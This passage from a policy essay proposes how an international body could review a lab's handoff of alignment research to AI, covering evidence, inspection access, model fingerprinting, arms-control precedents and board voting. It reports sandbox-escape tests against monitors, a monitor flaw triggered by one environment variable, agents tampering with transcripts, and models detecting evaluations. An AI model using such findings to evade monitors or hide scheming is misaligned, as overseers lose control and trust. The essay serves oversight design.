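In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can do, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

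The refusals are encouraging, but they are weak evidence in a safety case because a scheming model could refuse whenever its input looked like a test. The success rate among real attempts better indicates what the monitor would catch if the model tried to escape, and that rate has roughly tripled.

The trend seems unlikely to reverse by itself, because it comes from methods labs use to improve their models. Pachocki and colleagues found that better initial training on text and some changes to a model's architecture make it better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models can both make it better at controlling what it writes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and finds that other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning.

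A lab could submit monitoring results that were accurate in July and have a much weaker case by December, even if no one made a mistake. Reviewers should ask for new results on the exact model that will do the research, including how much it can work out without writing down its reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. If the lab's case depends on reading that reasoning, the lab should also explain what would replace this monitoring if it stopped working.

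### What should make the lab withdraw its claim?

Before the handoff begins, the lab should name the results that would defeat its argument for the handoff, because it has less reason to explain them away at that stage. It might agree to stop if its methods for detecting hidden aims fell below a stated success rate, if unnoticed escapes in tests rose above a stated level, or if the model behaved differently when it believed nobody was watching. It should also stop if an assumption behind many of its studies turns out to be false, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. An approval could also have an expiry date, but a date is a poor substitute for these conditions because the evidence could fail a week after the approval.

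Stopping is possible only if people can take the work back. After a year of reading summaries, the lab's researchers might no longer understand the experiments well enough to continue them. The lab should therefore keep a team that still does some of the research itself, and practise returning control to that team.

The table lists the evidence a lab would have to submit and how reviewers could check it. No existing body requires this set of evidence, which is drawn from the proposals and reviews above.

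| The lab submits | Reviewers check it by |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, with the model version, task, computers, duration and work that people will still check | Comparing it with computing records and work logs, and rejecting any wording that no result could contradict |
| A risk estimate, compared with both human supervision and delay | Recalculating it under less favourable assumptions |
| A list of the abilities the task needs, and who will supply each | Setting unpublished projects, including ones that people abandoned, and scoring the answers without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them |
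| Reasons for not using a weaker model, and evidence against hidden capabilities | Giving the weaker model the same tests, and having outside specialists try to draw out hidden skills |
| Evidence that the model is not scheming | Testing the lab's detection methods on models with and without planted aims |
| Evidence that good behaviour lasts through long projects | Running a supervised trial for several months, and watching whether copies of an older model repair small planted faults |
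| A map of the assumptions that its studies share | Removing one assumption at a time and seeing how much of the case is left |
| Error rates for its AI checkers, separately and together | Planting flaws and counting those that every checker misses |
| Current monitoring results for the exact model | Having a national AI institute repeat the tests with a monitor that the model has not met |
| The full safety case, with every passage it wants to keep from the public marked | Comparing the two versions and reporting whether the secret parts change the conclusion |
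| Conditions for withdrawal, and a plan for people to take the work back | Holding an unannounced drill in which the human team has to take over |

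## How could reviewers examine a secret model without leaking it?

Most of that evidence is inside the lab, and the most revealing checks require the most access to what the lab wants to keep secret. Testing the lab's detection methods, for example, requires training altered copies of one of its models. A review body has to know which secrets each check exposes, because a precaution that protects one kind of secret may not protect another.

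### Weights, methods, customers and weak spots

The model weights are the most valuable secret, but they may be the easiest to guard during a visit. Reviewers can test the model without holding a copy, and because the weights file is very large, the lab can watch for large transfers.

Training methods are harder to protect because a reviewer can remember them, and a bag search would not detect that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit knowledge, such as a lab's research strategy, from tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers improve an agent's performance.

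Logs of a model's use may contain customers' private conversations. This privacy problem is serious but manageable, because a handoff concerns the lab's own research, so the lab can usually leave customer data out.

Reviewers may also discover weaknesses that would help an attacker. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it runs, made the system misclassify the agents' traffic and become much less likely to monitor it. A thief or a scheming model could use that information. Unlike the weights, such a finding loses most of its value to an attacker once the lab fixes the fault.

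### What can each level of access test?

The shallowest access lets reviewers send a model questions and read its answers. They can set it unpublished research projects and judge whether it is good at the work. They can also see how it behaves in tests, but it may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

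Reviewers can learn more from the model's written reasoning and the logs of its past work. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could read the model's raw reasoning and query a version without the usual restrictions. Reviewers can use logs to test a lab's claims about what its AI has done, and records of human review to see how much of the work anyone checked.

Reading logs takes a lot of effort. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices, they had to review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The work was planned for two days but took six, and the AI analysis cost roughly $400,000. They had to delegate much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they could not query the model involved. They also had to ask OpenAI for a fuller set of transcripts, which shows that a review depends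 heavily on who selects the logs.

With access to the model's internals, reviewers can examine the weights, the numbers the model computes as it works, and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Checkpoints matter because signs of scheming can appear partway through training and then disappear from view. During one stretch of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 said it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. A reviewer who saw only the last checkpoint would miss such a trend. OpenAI has agreed to let METR sample checkpoints from its largest reinforcement learning run so far, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

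Internal access does not provide proof, however. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concluded that interpretability methods could not reliably verify a model's inner workings to other parties.

The deepest access lets reviewers run new training experiments, such as planting hidden aims in a model or checking whether a technique that keeps one model honest still works on a stronger one. These experiments reveal problems that the lab's own tests miss. For example, Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in its reward-seeking model "Hacker-Opus", even though the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. But the experiments also expose more about a lab's training methods than any other kind of access. Reviewers could run many of them on an older model and repeat only the most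 important on the model that would do the research.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers. Reviewers need checkpoints and training data to test this.
- Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion. Questioning the model gives some evidence, and training experiments show how far to trust it.
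- The model never attempted subversion while the lab was using it internally. Reviewers need the logs.
- The lab would detect subversive reasoning. Reviewers need the raw reasoning, and preferably experiments on models that have learned to hide it.

A review based only on questioning could therefore address just one of the four claims, and only in part. None of the four claims covers whether people still understand the research, which reviewers would have to learn from the lab's staff.

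Even reviewers with deep access could be deceived. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now. Governments that distrust each other would presumably want the highest level, so an international body would have to say plainly that it could not offer it.

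### Bringing the reviewers to the model

Giving reviewers access at the lab can be safer than giving them remote access. Remote access usually means sending credentials over the internet, and an attacker who broke into the reviewer's network might use those credentials to steal the model's weights or insert a hidden fault. When reviewers work on site, the lab can supply the computers and control what leaves the room.

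Other fields already give outsiders controlled access to confidential material. Banks give inspectors from the European Central Bank a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts read a company's source code on secured computers and cannot take copies, and every inspection is logged. Visitors to US facilities for highly classified information hand over their personal devices, and staff escort those without clearance.

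A handoff review could combine these rules. Suppose reviewers want to know how often a lab's methods detect hidden aims. They would bring their test into an isolated room, run it on the lab's machines and examine the details on screen. A lab employee and an official from the review body would then check the results before anything left the room, and the reviewers might leave with only the detection rate. Researchers who use confidential health records already face similar checks on what they can take away.

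Results can still leak information. A table of 1,000 scores with six digits each could hide about 2,500 characters of text, which is enough to describe a training trick but far too little to hold the model's weights. Rounding the scores to whole percentages would cut this by about two-thirds, but reviewers could still reveal what they remember.

The reviewers' files are also a risk to the lab. Charnock and colleagues mention that a US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. International organisations usually have legal immunity for their archives, which might protect a lab's secrets better than a contract with a private auditor. But immunity can make it harder to prosecute an official who leaks those secrets.

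### Living inside the lab

Chan and colleagues want governments to supervise frontier labs through embedded auditors, outsiders who work inside a lab continuously. They also want labs to report how they use AI systems in high-stakes research decisions. These measures address the danger that a lab hands research over to AI gradually, without announcing it. An annual visitor sees only that week's arrangements, but an embedded auditor could notice that people had stopped reading the experiments they supposedly reviewed.

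They also suggest requiring labs to automate research only in secure, isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection. This is mainly meant to contain the AI, but it would also help reviewers, because the lab could put their room inside the same environment instead of building a copy for them to inspect.

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, starting in early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that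 OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

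These are pilots, and they give outsiders far more than they had a year ago. But conversations and messages are unusually important evidence when reviewing a handoff. A lab might state in its safety case that people review a fifth of the AI's experiments, and its records might show a signature on every reviewed experiment. An employee could tell an auditor that the reviewers spend two minutes on each and no longer follow the statistics. A review body should ask for at least what Charnock and colleagues recommend, which is that evaluators get the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees who do similar risk assessments, and that the lab must explain any refusal.

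### Is the approved model the one doing the research?

A lab could show reviewers a well-behaved model and then use a different one, perhaps just a later version with some extra training. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, would help reviewers detect this. SHA-256, a common hash formula, turns the whole file of weights into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one weight produces a completely different one. Nobody can work back from the string to the weights, so the lab could publish it without revealing the model.

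The lab would compute the model file's fingerprint in front of the reviewers, using code they had inspected, and the reviewers would test that exact file. If the reviewers approved the handoff, every machine that did alignment research would report the fingerprint of the model it had loaded, and the review body would compare it with the one on record.

But the lab controls those machines, and it could make one send the approved fingerprint while running something else. Hardware attestation makes this harder. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a record of the software it has loaded. If that software then measures the weights, the signed record can include their fingerprint. Reviewers can check the signature with the manufacturer instead of taking the lab's word, but they have to trust the manufacturer and believe that nobody has extracted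 the key.

A matching fingerprint would not be enough, because the same weights can behave very differently with new instructions or more powerful tools. The record should cover those as well. Even a harmless bug fix would change the fingerprint, so the body would need a rule about which changes require another review. The lab could also run a different model in an undeclared data centre, which reviewers could detect only by accounting for the lab's computing power.

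The model might also tamper with the attestation records, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to do with their transcripts, so the records should go to a machine the model cannot reach.

How much of this works today? Fingerprints are an old and reliable technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, reviewed the rest in June 2025 and found that readiness varied widely:

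- Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, already allows some checks. The lab supplies a model, the evaluators supply a test, and both sides inspect the code that combines them. Each side learns only the result. The board doubted that this would keep secrets from every state.
- Labs could add tamper-detecting power meters and monitors of the traffic between chips to machines they already own. These would show how hard the chips were working but not what they were computing.
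- A new generation of chips might prove almost any fact about a computation without revealing anything else. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

Even on the hopeful estimate, chips whose design began when the board wrote would reach production at scale only in mid-2027, and labs would still own many older ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also lists older hardware among the problems of moving to attestation. For the next year or two, these tools could probably catch a careless or moderately dishonest lab, but reviewers should not rely on them to catch a government determined to cheat.

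### What can reviewers learn from arms control?

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar problem, since inspectors might see commercial and military secrets. The convention allows any member to request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. Under "managed access", the inspected state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether particular listed chemicals are present. It can also have inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of entering them all. If it does not give full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding is unrelated to the suspected violation.

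A lab could adapt the limit on chemical analysis by letting reviewers run a test and see only the score. Reviewers could also check a random sample of research records, though this would be much better at testing a lab's general honesty than at finding rare sabotage. If a lab had misdescribed 1% of its 10,000 experiments, reviewers who picked 200 at random would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one false description. But if a scheming model had sabotaged a single experiment, the same sample would have only a 2% chance of including it.

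The duty to offer an alternative when refusing access is most worth copying, because a refusal can hide the information reviewers need. For example, METR trusted Anthropic's monitoring less after seeing examples that the public had not seen. If a lab wouldn't reveal a training method, it might have to let a few cleared specialists use the method on a small model and report whether the model learned to cheat.

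Managed access would still be harder for AI. Most of what a chemical company wants to hide has nothing to do with weapons, but a lab's training method is direct evidence about scheming, because the rewards used in training can teach a model to deceive. If the lab hides the method, it also hides part of its safety case.

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses it to examine how a future AI treaty might organise inspections. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time. Treaties among many countries used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors were also eight to nine times as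 likely to use remote monitoring.

The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. It counts what governments agreed to and does not measure whether the inspections caught anyone. It does suggest that an international body with its own inspectors would be normal for an agreement among many countries but unusual for one between only the United States and China.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with visits when something looks wrong. That approach makes sense for detecting undeclared computing. Visits would have to come first when judging a handoff, because a power meter can't show whether a model is scheming. Remote monitoring would become more useful after an approval, when the main concern is whether the lab is doing what it described.

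Arms control inspections suggest one way to do this. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could check what came out without learning how the factory made it. Similarly, inspectors of a handoff could check the fingerprint of everything a lab loads onto its research machines without seeing the weights.

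States tend not to request challenge inspections when a suspected violator has a powerful patron. No state requested one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. One proposal is to have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This seems especially sensible for AI, since the most advanced labs are in the two most powerful countries.

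### What if the inspector works for a rival?

None of these arrangements can stop inspectors from sharing what they remember. A Chinese expert might spend a week at an American lab, learn how it makes its models such good researchers, and explain it to a Chinese lab the following month, and an American expert could do the same in reverse. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before evaluators can join a competitor, and note that a lab's own employees may be free to move immediately. A cooling-off period is a good way to prevent leaks to commercial rivals, but it doesn't help against an inspector who secretly reports to a government, since that person doesn't need to change jobs.

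A government might also treat its labs' models as military secrets and refuse any foreign inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as where computing takes place and how much there is, could reveal strategically sensitive information. This worry is reasonable, especially when a lab is close to a handoff.

Some leakage would be welcome, because everyone would be safer if a rival lab copied a better way to detect scheming. But a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too, so reviewers could not share everything labelled "safety".

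The usual protection is to let those being inspected reject individual inspectors. States must consent to each IAEA inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets, and OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who enter its offices. This can keep out a suspected spy, but so few people are qualified that a government could reject everyone except its friends. The body should publish how many people each government rejects, but not their names.

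The UN Scientific Advisory Board also discusses neutral data centres, which rival countries would build and guard together. Reviewers could run tests there without either side controlling the machines. But the lab would first have to send its weights to the centre, and it is hard to imagine the US government allowing that for a frontier model. A neutral centre might be useful sooner for older models, or for storing tests that neither side had seen.

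Review by a national institute with international observers looks more practical. At an American lab, cleared staff from CAISI would read the training records, interview employees and inspect the model's internals. The observers would not see any of that, but they would watch the lab compute the fingerprint, choose which experiments CAISI had to examine, and bring their own tests in sealed form. Those tests could run under confidential computing, so that the lab did not see the questions and the observers saw only the scores. The observers would need to limit the number of questions, because enough answers would help someone imitate the model.

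The chemical convention is a precedent here too. A state that requests a challenge inspection can ask to send an observer. The inspected state may refuse, but the refusal goes into the final report.

The observers could confirm which model CAISI had examined and how it did on tests that neither CAISI nor the lab had chosen. They could not confirm that CAISI had read the training records fairly, and those records might contain the best evidence about scheming. The observers could send written questions and receive screened answers. A close ally's institute, such as the UK's, might also see the full file, which would give Britain a second opinion. China would still have to take the word of American officials and their allies on the most important point, whether the records had been read fairly.

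That weakness has no good technical solution yet. If the United States and China want more, each would probably have to let the other's experts see something comparable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile factories. A side that abused its access would then risk losing it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use their AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity for verification together. They could practise on a model whose weights are already public, so that an inspector would have little to steal.

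If a government refused to admit even observers, the body should report that it had not reviewed the handoff. It should not guess at a conclusion from public information, because readers might mistake the guess for a review.

### What should be public afterwards?

Agreements between labs and evaluators differ greatly in how much the evaluators may publish. METR signed a confidentiality agreement for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. The newer pilots give evaluators more freedom. Transluce keeps editorial control, although OpenAI can request redactions. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may remove confidential information but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines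 to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive them. The same restriction would defeat the purpose of a handoff review, because the public would learn nothing about a handoff to a model that the lab never released.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a security hole, but a lab should not be able to delay the news that its safety case failed while it goes ahead with the handoff.

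The following rules are a proposal for a review body, based partly on these agreements and on the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues.

| Subject | What the body publishes | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The lab's exact claim and the fingerprint of the model | Nothing |
| Access | Everything reviewers asked for, and what the lab or government refused | The names of rejected inspectors |
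| Tests | Methods, scores and the number of attempts | The questions, until reviewers replace them |
| Training methods | Whether they support the lab's claim, in general terms | The details a competitor could copy |
| Security weaknesses | Their number and severity | How to exploit them, until the lab has fixed them or a deadline has passed |
| Staff interviews | Findings that other evidence supports, and the number that reviewers could not confirm | Names, and anything that identifies a speaker |
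| Customer data | Nothing | All of it |
| Conclusion | Separate findings on the facts, the results and the argument, with any dissent | Nothing |

The lab should be able to correct factual errors and propose redactions, while the reviewers decide whether a commercial secret justifies each redaction. The home government will probably insist on making the final decision about military secrets. In that case, the reviewers should still state whether the missing material changes their conclusion. The lab's board and its national regulator should receive the full report, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits in general.

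Publishing the fingerprint would also help whistleblowers, because an employee who saw a different fingerprint on the research machines would have something precise to report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts whistleblower protection among the ways to verify what a lab does. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. A changed fingerprint would be the easiest such lapse to spot, because anyone with access to the machines could see that the published conclusion was about another model.

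## Who should be members, and who should judge the case?

A published conclusion about a handoff is worth little unless people trust whoever wrote it. Proposals for international AI bodies often merge three roles that a review body should keep apart. Member states join, pay and agree to the rules. A governing board, which usually includes only some of the members, votes on the body's behalf. Experts read the safety case and judge whether the evidence supports it. A country that could suffer from a failed handoff has a good claim to membership, but its diplomats may not be able to tell whether a model is scheming.

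The IAEA separates membership, decision-making and inspection fairly well. All its members meet once a year in a General Conference, a 35-member Board of Governors makes most decisions, and staff carry out inspections. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, separates these roles much less. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, and either could veto a decision by the separate technical body.

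### Which countries should belong?

Universal membership would give the body the best claim to represent the people at risk. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and it was founded in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

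A month earlier, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, had compared the plans for this organisation with 14 other AI agreements and institutions. Most of the Western-led ones admit countries that share certain values, and focus on rights and safety. China's organisation would admit any sovereign state and focus on development. Guey and colleagues think both approaches have drawbacks, because selective bodies stay small and open ones agree on less.

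A handoff review needs a precise standard, so it is a serious problem if a broad membership can agree on less. A broad membership also tends to widen the agenda. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, Guterres announced initiatives on child safety, environmental transparency and help for countries that lack AI expertise (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). These may all be worthwhile, but a body that took them on would have less time for safety cases.

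It would probably also be slow. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and a full cycle of reports takes five to seven years. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that critics accuse the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. They recommend two reports on AI, a broad one that governments help write and a faster one, led by independent scientists, on advanced AI. Universal membership need not harm secrecy much, though, because most members would never see a lab's file.

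A club of countries that host frontier labs or supply chips would be quicker. Its members would have their own secrets to protect, and they could put direct pressure on a lab, because host governments can pass laws and suppliers can withhold chips. Access to chips is also the incentive behind Belfield's proposed agency. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that existing exclusive bodies choose members by economic status, like the G7, or by region, like the European Union. A club for labs and chips would need a new rule. Any sensible rule would include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China does not accept Taiwan as a state. Diplomats planning the IAEA in 1956 had a similar dispute over whether to invite the government in Beijing or the one in Taipei.

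The club's main weakness is that every member would have an AI industry that might profit from an approval, so people in other countries would have little reason to believe the club was protecting them.

Scher and colleagues would start with only two countries, the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Other governments could join the agreement later, but the Council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly.

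That speed depends on the two governments getting along, because the Council could do nothing new unless both agreed. The START treaties on nuclear weapons also relied on consensus between two rivals. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. A quarrel over Taiwan could stall a handoff review in the same way. A two-country body would show its secrets to the fewest people, but half of those people would work for the government with the most to gain from stealing them.

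Under the draft, the Council could invite other countries to join its debates and see sensitive information, without giving them a vote. The IAEA tried this in 1962 with Ghana and Tunisia, after its elections had repeatedly left out African candidates. Some governors called this arrangement "second-class membership".

### Countries without labs

Countries without AI labs would bear much of the risk of a handoff and have no models of their own to bargain with. India's delegate made a similar complaint while 12 countries were drafting the IAEA's statute, warning that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, the result would be "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" so far. In 1977 Niger said it would be absurd if the regions that produced much of the world's uranium could not make themselves heard. Countries that supply AI companies with minerals, electricity or sites for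 data centres could make the same argument now.

Middle powers could also be useful as judges. Canada, for example, has respected AI researchers and, as far as anyone knows, no company close to a handoff. It would gain less than the United States from approving an American lab's request, and less than China from blocking it. These countries could supply many of the reviewers, and their institutes could provide a second opinion, which a purely national review lacks.

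But a country with no lab also loses little from delay. Its government might vote against every handoff, or trade its vote for chips or aid. This risk is a good reason not to let governments vote on the evidence, but it hardly justifies excluding them from membership.

A harder objection is that a body without the United States and China would have almost nothing to review. The UN's scientific panel shows how little broad support can achieve on its own, since the vote to appoint it gave no one access to an American lab. The United States asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Newsday reports that the result was 117 to 2, with China, Russia and many American allies in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel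 "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, although it only writes reports.

The body would at first need the United States more than China. If Scher and colleagues are roughly right about the six-month gap, the first request for a handoff will probably come from an American lab. The body could review that request without China as a member, but would probably miss the handoff if the United States had not joined. However, American labs would not accept review for long if their Chinese rivals avoided it, so the body would eventually need both countries.

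Without either, the body could still write standards, train reviewers and examine any lab that volunteered with its government's permission. The objection is persuasive about which members are essential, but it doesn't justify excluding others.

### Seventy years of argument over the IAEA's Board

The IAEA gives countries with advanced nuclear technology extra influence, but doesn't let them decide everything. Under its statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" for the next Board. It also designates the most advanced country in any of eight regions not represented among the ten, which currently brings the total to 13. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, with set numbers for most regions, including five for Latin America and four for Africa. Elected members must step down after one term, but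 the Board can designate the same countries every year.

Governments have argued about this formula since before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the dispute through the agency's archives. Israel complained in 1956 that no other major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". The first Board had 23 seats. African and Middle Eastern countries had an informal promise of a second elected seat for their region, but it soon failed because the Conference did not elect their candidate. By 1969 the United States itself was describing the designated countries as "11 de facto permanent members".

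Nobody has settled what "most advanced" means. An expert group that the Board set up in 1995 found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weigh them. In 1999 the members approved a larger Board of 43 seats. The change needs acceptance by two-thirds of the members and a 90% vote for a list that assigns every country to a region. The IAEA says it still has not taken effect. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft of the list existed, some said that even its existence would be too sensitive to admit, and others said there were several drafts.

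"Most advanced" would be harder to define for AI. A country might lead in models, chips, computing power or safety research, and its position could change within a year. The founders of a review body should therefore agree at the start on a measure and on a date when the seats expire unless members renew the formula. If they wait, the countries that benefit from the old formula will have a strong incentive to prolong negotiations.

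### One vote under three rules

An AI board could copy the IAEA's split of 13 designated seats and 22 elected by all the members. The ten most advanced members would get designated seats. If chipmaking counted as well as models, they might be the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, India and Singapore. The other three designated seats would go to the leading countries in Latin America, Eastern Europe and Africa. Germany could reasonably object to Singapore having a designated seat when it did not.

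Suppose an American lab asks to hand over its alignment research. CAISI finds the safety case adequate and the British institute does not, so the question goes to the board. Eighteen governments think the case is inadequate, and eleven, including the United States, think it is adequate. Five abstain, and one cannot vote because it is behind on its dues. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* count only yes and no votes, so a simple majority would be 15 of 29 and two-thirds would be 20.

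The result depends on the voting rule, and also on which motion the board votes on.

| Rule | "The case is adequate" (11 for, 18 against) | "The case is inadequate" (18 for, 11 against) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Fails | Passes |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | Fails | Fails, two votes short |
| Simple majority, with a veto for the lab's host | Fails | Passes the count, but the United States vetoes it |

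If the lab needs the board to find its case adequate, it fails under all three rules. If it may go ahead unless the board finds the case inadequate, two of the three rules let it proceed against the judgement of most governments that voted. The lab should have to win the vote, because it is asking others to accept a risk.

The threshold matters more when most governments favor the lab. If 18 voted for it and 11 against, a simple majority rule would approve a handoff that more than a third of the voters thought unsafe, while a two-thirds rule would block it. The two-thirds rule seems reasonably cautious for a decision that people may be unable to reverse. The founding agreement would have to set the threshold. The IAEA's rules let a simple majority decide that a new kind of question needs two-thirds, and under a rule like that, governments could fight over the threshold before every difficult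 vote.

Abstentions can also decide the result. In September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions and one country unable to vote because of arrears, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The 23 votes in favor were 88% of the votes cast, but one short of two-thirds of all 35 seats. An earlier resolution on Iran, in November 2025, passed with only 19 votes because 12 members abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. For a handoff, it would be safer to require two-thirds of all the seats, so that an undecided government's abstention would not make approval easier.

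The United States might refuse to join without a veto, but a host government can already stop a review by refusing access to the lab. A veto over the conclusion would also let it suppress bad findings. If each big power had a veto, as in the two-country Council, China could block every American request, however good the evidence. Vetoes can also stop a body from updating its standards. Wasil and colleagues mention accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that works by consensus.

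None of these rules would make governments base their votes on the evidence. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the September resolution on Iran, and China and Russia predictably opposed it. A vote on an American lab would probably divide along similar lines. The board should therefore approve the budget, appoint the experts and decide how to act on their finding, but the experts alone should make the finding. If governors had doubts, they could send the report back once with written questions, and the body could publish the questions and answers.

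### Can the experts be independent?

Most people who could judge a handoff work for a frontier lab, used to work for one, or might like to. The European Commission (2025) required candidates for its scientific panel on AI to show that they were independent of every AI provider, when they applied and throughout their term. That is a good rule for current ties, but extending it to former lab employees would exclude many of the people who know where a safety case is likely to be weak.

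Recusal, where an expert steps aside from a particular case, is a better way to deal with past ties. Reviewers should step aside if they have recently worked for the lab, are discussing a job with it or own its shares. The shares may matter most, since labs often pay staff partly in stock, and a former employee's savings could depend on the decision. Ties to a rival lab can bias a reviewer the other way, since someone with a lot of Google shares might gain if OpenAI had to wait.

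Recusal works only if people disclose their interests. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* describes three levels of openness in other fields. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence. A handoff review should publish declarations in a searchable database, as the medicines agency does, because journalists and rival labs would notice omissions that a committee missed.

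The experts should not write their own conflict-of-interest rules. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the UN's AI panel has to rely on its own co-chairs and vice-chairs because governments could not agree on detailed principles. A universal membership is well suited to writing these rules, since the work requires no secret information and can be finished before the first request arrives.

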